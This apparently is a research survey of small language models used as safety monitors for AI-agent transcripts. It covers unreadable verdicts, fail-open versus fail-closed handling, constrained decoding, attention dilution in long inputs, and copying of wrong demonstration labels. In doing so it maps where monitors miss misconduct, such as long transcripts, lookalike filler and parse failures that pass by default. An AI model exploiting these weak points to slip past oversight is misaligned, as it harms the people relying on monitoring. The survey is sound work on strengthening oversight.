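*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested how note length affected seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models extracted facts from 105 clinical notes and returned them in JSON or one of two similar formats. Parsers could read 80.9% of the answers from models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, 82.6% at 8 billion and 90.3% at 14 billion. Answers failed to parse slightly more often for longer notes, but the correlation was only −0.081, so length accounted for less than 1%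 of the variation. The instructions mattered far more than length. Llama 3.1 8B produced readable JSON for 59.8% of notes when asked for anything relevant, and for 97.8% when asked for something specific, such as medications.

Those notes were short, averaging under 3,000 tokens. *LongNovel* (2026) used much longer texts and a task closer to monitoring, in which models checked summaries of novels for false statements. Half the summaries contained errors. Llama 3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 52.5% when the source text was about 16,000 tokens long, 7.7% at 32,000 and zero at 64,000. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, then inspected all of Llama's unreadable answers by hand. They found that the model had either repeated itself or written a new summary instead of checking the one it was given, so the parser was not at fault. If Llama's readable answers at 32,000 tokens were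 right about half the time, only about 15% of its answers were readable.

Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size, stayed between 48% and 61% balanced accuracy up to 100,000 tokens without collapsing in this way, though that is little better than guessing. After training on the task with texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, it scored 77% at 16,000 tokens and 76% at 100,000. Llama also improved with training, but still fell to 31% at 100,000 tokens.

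Part of Llama's collapse may come from the setup. For the longer texts, the researchers extended the open models' context windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B already has a 128,000-token window, so if they applied the extension to Llama too, they may have damaged the model.

Long answers, like long prompts, can cause parse failures. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models up to 2,000 items to classify and count, and parse errors reached nearly 30%. Most of these models were not small. The models had to list a result for every item in at most 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten tokens per item with 2,000 items. A monitor that writes one verdict per transcript would not have that problem.

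A monitor may face a similar problem if it explains itself before giving a verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's, because its explanations could hit the limit on answer length before it reached the verdict. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared possible judges and found that step-by-step reasoning left nearly a fifth of responses without a readable verdict and did not improve agreement with human graders. An operator who sees more unreadable verdicts when transcripts are long should check the answer limit before concluding that the model is misreading the transcripts.

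Requiring a specific answer format can itself lower accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested this separately from the effect of longer instructions, using a set of hard mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheap model, scored 88.7% with ordinary step-by-step instructions, 80.7% with longer ones, and 52.5% when it also had to answer in JSON. The JSON requirement therefore lowered its score over three times as much as the longer instructions did. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions.

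### What unreadable verdicts do to a monitor

When a monitor's verdict is unreadable, the software that uses the verdict still has to do something with the transcript. Suppose a monitor reads 20,000 transcripts, 200 of them bad. When its verdicts are readable, it misses 5% of the bad transcripts and flags 10% of the good ones. Now suppose 10% of its verdicts become unreadable, equally often for good and bad transcripts.

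| Unreadable verdicts | Bad transcripts missed | Miss rate | Good transcripts flagged | False alarm rate | Flags to review | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% | 1,980 | 10% | 2,170 | 8.8% |
| Count as "pass" | 29 | 14.5% | 1,782 | 9% | 1,953 | 8.8% |
| Count as "flag" | 9 | 4.5% | 3,762 | 19% | 3,953 | 4.8% |
| Become random guesses | 19 | 9.5% | 2,772 | 14% | 2,953 | 6.1% |

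If unreadable verdicts count as passes, 20 bad transcripts with unreadable verdicts get through, along with 9 that the monitor misjudged. The miss rate nearly triples. The number of flags falls by 10%, so the system looks slightly better to reviewers than before.

If they count as flags, the monitor misses one fewer bad transcript than it did originally, but reviewers have 1,783 more flags to check, an increase of 82%. At five minutes each, the extra flags take about 149 hours to check. Reviewers who rush to keep up may miss bad transcripts.

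The table assumes that unreadable verdicts are spread evenly across transcripts. If long transcripts are harder for the monitor and also more likely to contain misconduct, the "pass" rule misses more misconduct. If 30% of verdicts on transcripts with misconduct were unreadable, the miss rate would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding agents from sending out confidential data. The filter blocks the message whenever the verdict is unreadable, because a leak is irreversible and a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found agent software whose safety check does the opposite and allows an action when it cannot read the model's reply.

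Benchmarks usually apply neither rule. If a benchmark counts every unreadable verdict as an error, it scores the verdict as a miss on a bad transcript and a false alarm on a good one. The monitor in the example would then have a balanced accuracy of 83%, although it would have 88% in practice under either rule. By the same reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's score of zero on long novels would become 50% with a fixed default. A monitor that always gives the same answer would also score 50%, so the model would still be useless as a checker.

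Some researchers leave out unreadable verdicts instead. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of agents' tool calls, excluded cases that still had no verdict after two retries. In the example, this would give a miss rate of 5% even though 2,000 transcripts went unchecked. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often judges change their verdicts when a policy is reworded. It reports that rate both without the unreadable answers and with all of them counted as changes. The true rate must lie between the two.

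Such bounds are possible only if the software records its failures. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Their program turned any unreadable first verdict into a vote for answer A and did not record when it did this. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points after some debates, but the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

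### Forcing a valid label

Constrained decoding removes parse failures by limiting the model's output to the required format, such as SAFE or UNSAFE. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software blocks the tokens that would break the format and chooses from the rest.

Constrained decoding can return a verdict even when the model was not about to give one. Suppose a monitor is about to summarise the transcript instead of judging it. It gives SAFE a probability of 0.02%, UNSAFE 0.01%, and almost all the rest to words that could begin a summary. Constrained decoding still returns SAFE. If the software then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one, the monitor appears 67% confident in that verdict.

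If these forced verdicts are no better than chance, the result is the last row of the table. If the model defaults to SAFE when uncertain, the result is the same as counting unreadable verdicts as passes. Either way, the parse failure rate drops to zero, so the operator can no longer see that something went wrong with one verdict in ten.

Constrained decoding can still improve accuracy. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt. Every model reached 100% valid output, and Llama 3.2 1B's content accuracy rose from 77% to as much as 99%. But valid output could still be meaningless. In one case, the model produced a correctly formatted email whose body was the numbers 1 to 5.

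*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found losses instead. Across three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, constrained decoding raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100% but cut the share of correct ones from 19.7% to 11.0%. Answers that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. One of the three models improved. Most of the tasks needed a few steps of reasoning, and the required format left no room to write them down. That may explain much of the difference from Chavan's results, but not all of it. Ray also had a 1.5-billion-parameter model fill in calendar entries, and its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% even though every entry was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

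Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. In a smaller test, four models answered 40.7% of questions correctly this way, and 26.8% when they had to answer in the required format immediately. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also kept the explanation before the verdict when it introduced a fixed format, and unreadable verdicts fell from about 24% to almost none.

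A model can lose accuracy on longer inputs even when its answer format is guaranteed. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among permitted answers instead of writing text. On LongBench, a collection of questions about long documents, its accuracy was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000. The longer documents came with different questions, which may have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

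## Does length do harm whatever the text says?

Jev's longer documents came with different questions, so its losses don't show whether length itself does harm. Testing that requires keeping the question and the evidence the same and changing only the amount of other text around them. In such experiments, most models get worse as text is added, by amounts that depend on the model and the kind of text. The mathematics of attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, also gives a reason to expect some loss.

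### How attention works

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. Attention is the step in a layer that updates a token's list with information from earlier tokens. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives the standard calculation, in which the layer computes three more lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the token holds, and the value is the information itself.

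Suppose a monitor has read a transcript and is about to write its verdict. At the last token, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compare the last token's query with the key of each token j by multiplying them number by number, adding up the products and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists. The result is a score, zⱼ, which is high when the query and key match.
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function: wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_T)), where T is the number of tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one.
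3. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

Any token added to the input takes some attention weight from all the others. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 1, the weight of the first falls to 53%, though its score is still 2. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it helps to cut whatever is irrelevant, because a model has to divide its attention over the whole input, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*.

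### How one token's weight shrinks

Now suppose that one token matters, such as the name of a deleted audit log, and that it competes with n irrelevant tokens. The irrelevant tokens all have the score s, and the relevant one has the score s + Δ. Its weight is

w = exp(s + Δ) / (exp(s + Δ) + n·exp(s)) = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + n).

With Δ = 6, exp(Δ) is about 403, so the relevant token has a weight of 403/503, or 0.80, against 100 competitors, but 0.04 against 10,000.

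Solving for Δ gives the lead that the token needs to keep a given weight:

Δ = ln n + ln(w / (1 − w)).

The last term is constant for a fixed w, so the lead has to grow like the logarithm of n. Every tenfold increase in irrelevant text adds 2.3 to the required lead.

| Irrelevant tokens | Weight when Δ = 6 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 8.3 |
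| 10,000 | 0.04 | 10.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 12.9 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves the same logarithmic rule for several relevant tokens. The combined weight of k such tokens is k·exp(Δ) / (k·exp(Δ) + n), so repeating a passage offsets the dilution. The guard models in *LongGuard* (2026) fit this formula, since their attention to an unsafe passage shrank as the harmless text got longer and recovered when the researchers repeated the passage.

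Designers can also change the attention formula. One method in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) multiplies every score by a constant times the logarithm of the input length, n. If the constant is 1, exp(Δ) becomes roughly n to the power Δ, which outgrows n whenever Δ is above 1. But according to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), attention averages over more and more tokens if the multiplier grows too slowly, and collapses onto the single best match if it grows too fast. That collapse is harmful if the best match is the wrong passage.

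### What the formula leaves out

Irrelevant text scores higher when it resembles the relevant passage. In a log of file operations, 50 harmless deletions resemble the harmful one far more than the agent's greetings do. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with scores of 9 for the right passage, 8 for a passage on the same topic that lacks the answer, and 1 for an unrelated passage. With 100 unrelated passages in the prompt, the right one gets 97% of the weight. Replacing ten of them with passages on the same topic cuts that to 21%. Replacing the other ninety cuts it only to 3%, so the first ten cause most of the drop.

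Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy. They filled 128,000-token prompts with passages and asked three models, with 7, 8 and 80 billion parameters, questions that one passage could answer. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5 7B's total loss in accuracy came from turning the first tenth of the filler into lookalike passages. The 80-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell along a similar curve. Filtering out lookalikes helped mostly by shortening the prompt, unless the filter removed almost all of them.

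The formula also describes a single attention head, which is one copy of the calculation. Models run many heads in each layer, and some may specialise in finding the kind of token that matters. In the Gemma 4 models, most layers attend only to nearby text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes four or five of these local layers for every global layer, which attends to the whole prompt. In the local layers, n stops growing once the prompt is longer than the window, but evidence from far back can reach the answer only through the global layers.

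Position affects the scores too, because most models adjust them by the distance between two tokens. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that a model must distinguish positions it rarely or never saw in training. If two distant positions produce similar adjustments, a head may confuse a lookalike with the evidence. Models also give heavy weight to the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks because they absorb weight when nothing else matches well. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that losing half the weight to a sink does more harm in a long prompt, where the other half must cover more text.

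Training can shift this balance. *FocuSFT* (2026) measured a model's attention as it wrote its response in one 4,096-token record of an agent's work. The model gave 13.5% of its attention to the actual content after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.4% after training with a method designed to counter dilution. The formula therefore explains why accuracy might fall with length, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular model's accuracy will fall.

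### Adding text that says nothing

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens in between. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HumanEval (programming) and a simple exercise in adding three of 50 listed numbers.

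They began with essays as filler and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. On the addition exercise, both models could usually find the numbers but often failed to add them correctly. With about 7,000 tokens of context, Llama's score for exact recitation was only 8 points lower than with no filler, but its addition accuracy fell 59 points from 96%. Mistral lost 2 points on recitation and 44 on addition.

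Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller but did not go away. With 30,000 spaces, Llama was 48 points worse at addition and Mistral 30 points worse at school mathematics. In one example, a model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly restated these facts, including that x2 equals 100, but then answered that it could not work out x3 without the value of x2.

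Models still attend to spaces, so in their strictest test Du and colleagues masked the filler. The model could then attend only to the facts and the question, with a gap of 30,000 positions between them. The table shows accuracy in percent without the gap and with it.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
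| MMLU | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because masked tokens get no attention weight. The remaining explanation is the distance between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier work that attributes the problem to training, in which some positions occur much less often than others.

Distance can't explain the whole loss either. In another test, they put the spaces before the facts and left the question right after the facts, so the distance between facts and question did not change. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. The spaces do compete for attention in this test, whereas masking removed that competition in the earlier one, and both models lost accuracy in both. So at least two things probably go wrong as a prompt grows.

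The exact numbers warrant some caution. A prompt with a gap of 30,000 masked positions is unlike anything in ordinary training, and masking lowered Llama's HumanEval score by 50 points, compared with 19.4 for spaces. Since the score fell further even with the distraction removed, the gap itself probably caused some of the drop. Mistral's context window is also only 32,000 tokens, so the longest prompts nearly filled it.

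Du and colleagues also tested three proprietary models on the prompts padded with spaces. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points and scored perfectly on addition throughout. Gemini 2.0 lost up to 11 points on programming but gained 6 to 9 on school mathematics. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It probably failed to pick an option on many questions, so this looks more like a refusal or a change of format than a loss of knowledge. The published table also lists identical figures for Claude on addition and programming, which is probably a copying error.

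The proprietary models mostly held up much better than the two small open ones. This fits the idea that length harms small models more, but the companies do not publish the sizes of the proprietary models, and the training also differs.

### Long prompts made of correct examples

If length does harm by itself, correct and relevant demonstrations should eventually do harm too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on MATH-500 in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They mainly studied ways to have a model write its own instructions, but noticed that Ministral 3 8B did much worse when its prompt contained worked solutions. They compared three solutions picked at random with three that resembled the question. The similar ones came from problems the model only sometimes solved and were about three times as long.

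To test whether length was responsible, they cut the similar solutions from three to one, which brought the prompt down to the length of the random set. They also counted the replies that gave a demonstration's answer instead of answering the question asked. The last column of the table shows how often the other replies were correct.

| Demonstrations | Average prompt tokens | Correct | Answered a demonstration | Correct among other replies |
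|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | none to answer | 87.5% |
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% | 80% |
| 1 similar | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% | 80% |
| 3 similar | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% | 74% |

At the same prompt length, one demonstration and three gave almost the same accuracy, so the number of tokens predicts the loss better than the number of demonstrations. Studies of demonstration counts usually lack this comparison. But accuracy fell to 26.5% mostly because the model solved a demonstration's problem instead of the one it was asked. Among replies that did not give a demonstration's answer, accuracy fell only from about 80% to 74% as the prompt tripled in length. Even that drop may not be due to length, because the problems left out of this comparison may have been easier or harder than the others.

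So a long prompt may do harm here mainly by making it harder for the model to tell which problem to solve, and a clearer separator before the question might recover much of the loss. The result also comes from one model on one task. On the same benchmark, three random solutions lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 3 points and raised Gemma 4 E4B's from 67.7% to 77.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to hold the quality of the demonstrations fixed. For each of 318 problems, they wrote a paraphrase with the same solution method but a different final answer. Including one such paraphrase with its correct solution helped a great deal. When they lengthened the prompt by repeating that demonstration, accuracy rose a little further at first, then fell below the score with no demonstrations.

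They conclude that length alone is enough to push accuracy below the baseline. The experiment rules out bad or irrelevant examples as the cause, but not the confusion they had just measured, in which the model answers the wrong problem. A prompt with dozens of copies of one solved problem, followed by a single unsolved one, seems likely to cause that mistake, and they don't report how often it happened in this test. The cause may not matter much to an operator, since continuing to add correct examples made the model worse either way.

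### The same question in a longer document

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the broadest test with fixed questions, covering 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 8B. Chroma sells a database that picks out relevant passages for AI applications, so it gains if customers put less in their prompts. But it published its code, and its main finding agrees with that of Du and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and at Amazon.

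Most of Chroma's experiments hide a sentence (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and ask a question about it. Chroma changed the length of the haystack and kept the needle and question the same. Accuracy fell with length in all the experiments, and fell faster when the needle and the question had less in common. The better models could answer even the difficult questions when the haystack was short, so the questions alone were not too hard for them. Adding one misleading sentence on the same topic lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

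All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into a random order. Both versions contain the same number of tokens, so the order of the filler must affect how much harm it does. This is hard to reconcile with simple dilution, and Chroma offers no explanation.

It also gave the models 306 questions about a user's past conversations, either with the full history of about 113,000 tokens or with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version, and letting them reason first narrowed the gap without closing it. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer. The task is similar to monitoring a long transcript, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the evidence.

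In the simplest task, models had to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. All of them got worse as the sequence grew. Once it reached about 5,000 words, Qwen3 8B sometimes wrote about needing to chill out and go to the beach. In this task the answer gets longer with the prompt, so the results are poor evidence about monitors, which write short answers to long prompts.

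*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that models use information at the start and end of a prompt better than information in the middle. Chroma tried the needle in 11 positions and found no notable difference, though in the copying task models placed the odd word more accurately when it came early. The effect of position therefore seems to depend on the task and perhaps on the age of the model. Du and colleagues still measured large losses when they put the evidence at the very start or directly before the question, so good placement isn't a full remedy.

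### Advertised and usable context

A model's usable context is the longest input at which it still does a given task well enough. It is often much shorter than the advertised context window.

Researchers have had to keep replacing their tests of how much context a model can use. The plain needle test became too easy because the question and the needle share words. NoLiMa (2025) removed the shared words. For example, the question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. RULER (2024) added tasks that require combining several pieces of information, but *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dropped RULER's aggregation tasks because the best models had nearly stopped making mistakes on them.

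Huang and colleagues tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Overall scores were on average 24.3% lower when they covered lengths up to a million tokens than when they covered lengths only up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 with its reasoning switched off lost 60.5%. Models that reason before answering generally lost less. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from a prompt, also found that extra reasoning helped more of the models when the context was long, although its longer contexts may simply contain harder material.

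The losses also depended on the skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50 when the range of input lengths went up to a million tokens, while its score for classifying items from labelled demonstrations was still 98. A model can therefore handle a very long list of demonstrations but be unreliable at finding a passage in a document of the same length. But the smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters, so their results are not direct evidence about cheap monitors.

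*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a limit for a single small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which was old by late 2026. The model performed well up to about 55,000 tokens, or 43% of its advertised 128,000-token window, and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers used texts at their natural length instead of padding them, which avoids strange prompts, but the longer texts may also have been harder.

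### Do small models have shorter usable contexts?

The best comparison within families comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which tested 26 models on questions about collections of documents at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact in one document, some required combining several documents, and some asked about things that did not exist, to see whether the model would invent an answer. All but one got worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 points. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, scored below 30% at both lengths.

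| Family | Parameters | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B | 79.4% | 59.6% | 75% |
| Qwen3 | 30B | 78.0% | 69.9% | 90% |
| Qwen3 | 235B | 90.2% | 79.9% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 54.1% | 44.2% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 69.8% | 42.1% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 84.8% | 58.3% | 69% |

In the Qwen3 family, the small model clearly loses more as the input gets longer. The 4B model scored almost the same as the 30B model at 32,000 tokens, but 10 points lower at 128,000 and 14 points lower at 200,000. The opposite is true in the Llama 3.1 family, where the 8B model lost the least and narrowly beat the 70B model at 128,000 tokens.

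The 8B model's overall score may have stayed fairly steady partly because two changes offset each other. In the longer collections, it got worse at finding facts that were there, but it also invented answers less often (32% of the time, down from 40%). In a monitor, the same changes would produce more misses and fewer false alarms.

Whether small models have shorter usable contexts also depends on how an operator defines "usable". If a monitor needs 75% accuracy on this test, Qwen3 4B is usable at 32,000 tokens but not at 128,000, while Qwen3 235B is usable at both. Llama 3.1 8B is usable at neither length, and the 405B model only at 32,000. By this standard, the larger of the two models in each family has the longer usable context. If a model must instead keep 80% of its 32,000-token accuracy at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B passes and the larger Llama models fail. The first standard matters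 more to an operator, because a monitor that is equally inaccurate at every length would meet the second and still be no use.

Model size also predicts accuracy less well than model family does. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 4B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B, and at 128,000 it still led by 17 points. None of these figures isolates the effect of length, because a larger collection also gives a model more documents to combine. Accuracy fell fastest on questions that required combining documents.

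Newer small models have improved a lot. Google DeepMind tested its Gemma models on MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. At 128,000 tokens, with eight such requests, the scores were:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 13.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B | 19.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B | 25.4 |
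| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 43.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B, of which 3.8B are active for each token | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 66.4 |

On this task, the smallest Gemma 4 model beat the largest Gemma 3 model with less than a tenth of the parameters, probably in part because the Gemma 4 models reason before they answer. Current small models still trail large models of their own generation. The 31B Gemma 4 model scored more than three times as high as the 2.3B one.

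These scores are for one length only. A model that scored low at 128,000 tokens may have done just as badly at 8,000, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to length. It also includes only one Gemma 3 model, so it can't show whether the gap between small and large models of the same generation has narrowed. An operator choosing between the 4.5B and 12B models for a monitor would need to run both on the same cases at several lengths.

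## Do small models copy the errors in their examples?

A longer list of demonstrations adds more than length. If some of the labels are wrong, it also adds mistakes for the model to copy, and even correct demonstrations can mislead a model that copies the wrong thing from them. A monitor could go wrong in four ways:

- It learns a false rule. If the demonstrations label deleted audit logs SAFE, it passes the next deleted log.
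- It favours a label because that label is common in the prompt or came last.
- It repeats the text of a demonstration, such as a reason that has nothing to do with the new case.
- It repeats its own earlier mistakes, if its past verdicts are still in the prompt.

Most of the research is about wrong labels, and the early results seem to conflict.

### Early experiments with wrong labels

These experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are now obsolete. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations with randomly chosen labels. Random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most of the setups they compared, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores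 more, by 3 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because with two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, and the wrong ones follow no rule that a model could learn. Several of the models also did little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification.

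Consistently wrong labels can do much more harm. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model would keep its accuracy if it ignored the swap and fall below 50% if it learned it. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often didn't drop below 50%.

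Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they already know about a label's meaning. But they defined "small" partly by the result. They counted every GPT-3 model as small, even the one with 175 billion parameters, because none fell well below 50% accuracy. Some of these models did fall to about 50%, and a monitor with that accuracy would be useless even though it had not learned the false rule.

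Their results for Google's PaLM models also suggest that training matters as much as size. When all labels were swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, a version with extra training to follow instructions, never did clearly worse than guessing, even at 540 billion parameters. General-purpose models used as monitors have usually had similar training, so a small monitor that resists swapped labels may do so because of its training rather than its size.

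Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found that small models do copy false labels. They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets, and made every label wrong in a consistent way. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models, corrected for each model's preference for particular labels.

| Model | Parameters | Correct labels | All labels wrong | Loss in points |
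|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 54.2% | 42.0% | 12.2 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 65.5% | 37.4% | 28.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | 61.7% | 45.2% | 16.5 |

The 6-billion-parameter model lost the most. For most datasets, it lost more as Halawi and colleagues added demonstrations, up to the maximum of 40. It was copying the errors, since after 40 demonstrations it chose the particular wrong label they taught about twice as often as it had at the start. With 40 random labels it lost 15 points, and with half the labels wrong it lost 12. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern for LLaMA and Falcon models, which usually did significantly worse with swapped labels on tasks they could do at all.

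Much of the conflict therefore comes from how each experiment changed the labels. Random labels had little effect on most models because they contain no rule to learn, while some small models followed the false rule that swapped labels teach.

### How a model copies a label

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, credits Elhage and colleagues with identifying them in 2021. Suppose a prompt contains the name "Alice Johnson" and, much later, the word "Alice" again. The copying takes three steps:

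1. In an early layer, another head adds to each token some information about the token before it. "Johnson" now carries the information that it follows "Alice".
2. At the second "Alice", the induction head looks for tokens that followed an earlier "Alice" and finds "Johnson".
3. The head raises the probability that the next token will be "Johnson".

In a list of demonstrations, the word "Label:" comes before every answer. At the final "Label:", a simple induction head would attend to all the earlier labels and raise the probability of the most common one, regardless of the new case's content.

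Halawi and colleagues found heads in GPT-J that copy more selectively, which they call false induction heads. In one test, the demonstrations labeled vegetables "sport". When the model reached "beet", one head attended to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and copied "sport".

The copied errors arise mostly in the later layers. Halawi and colleagues read GPT-J's predictions at intermediate points in its 28 layers and found that correct and false demonstrations gave similar accuracy until about layer 13. After that, accuracy with false demonstrations got worse. On all but one dataset, the prediction at layer 16 was more accurate than the model's final answer.

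Switching off five of the false induction heads, about 1% of all the heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and false demonstrations. Switching off five random heads barely helped. This is good evidence that the false induction heads cause some of the copying, but most of the gap remained. When only half the labels were wrong, which is closer to what an operator might face, the five heads accounted for about 15% of the gap.

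Switching off such heads may also do damage. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that related heads help models with useful tasks, such as decoding a cipher or adding in base 8. These tasks require a model to pick up a new rule from its prompt, which a monitor also needs to do.

### Do small models ignore wrong labels?

Later experiments don't support a simple rule about size. *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, giving each four demonstrations. Wrong labels lowered the scores of nine models by at most 6 points, but lowered Llama 2 70B's by 18.6. This fits the idea that large models follow wrong labels more, which *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tried to explain mathematically. But the chat version of Llama 2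 70B was among the other nine. It is the same size, so its extra training probably explains its smaller drop, as with Flan-PaLM.

Shivagunde and colleagues also replaced the labels with random English words but still graded the answers against the original labels. Nine of the ten models scored below 8%. Even GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped from 40.7% to 3.7%. The models had mostly stopped using the original labels, presumably because they copied the random words instead. A small model can therefore copy the label words in its examples while being almost unaffected by whether those examples are correct.

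Two studies differ on whether small models can learn swapped labels from demonstrations. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels". But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters did learn swapped labels on some tasks, such as calling hateful text "non-hate", and they got better at it with more demonstrations. These models rely partly or wholly on a design other than attention, so they may not be typical of small models, but they show that a model with few parameters can still follow a false rule.

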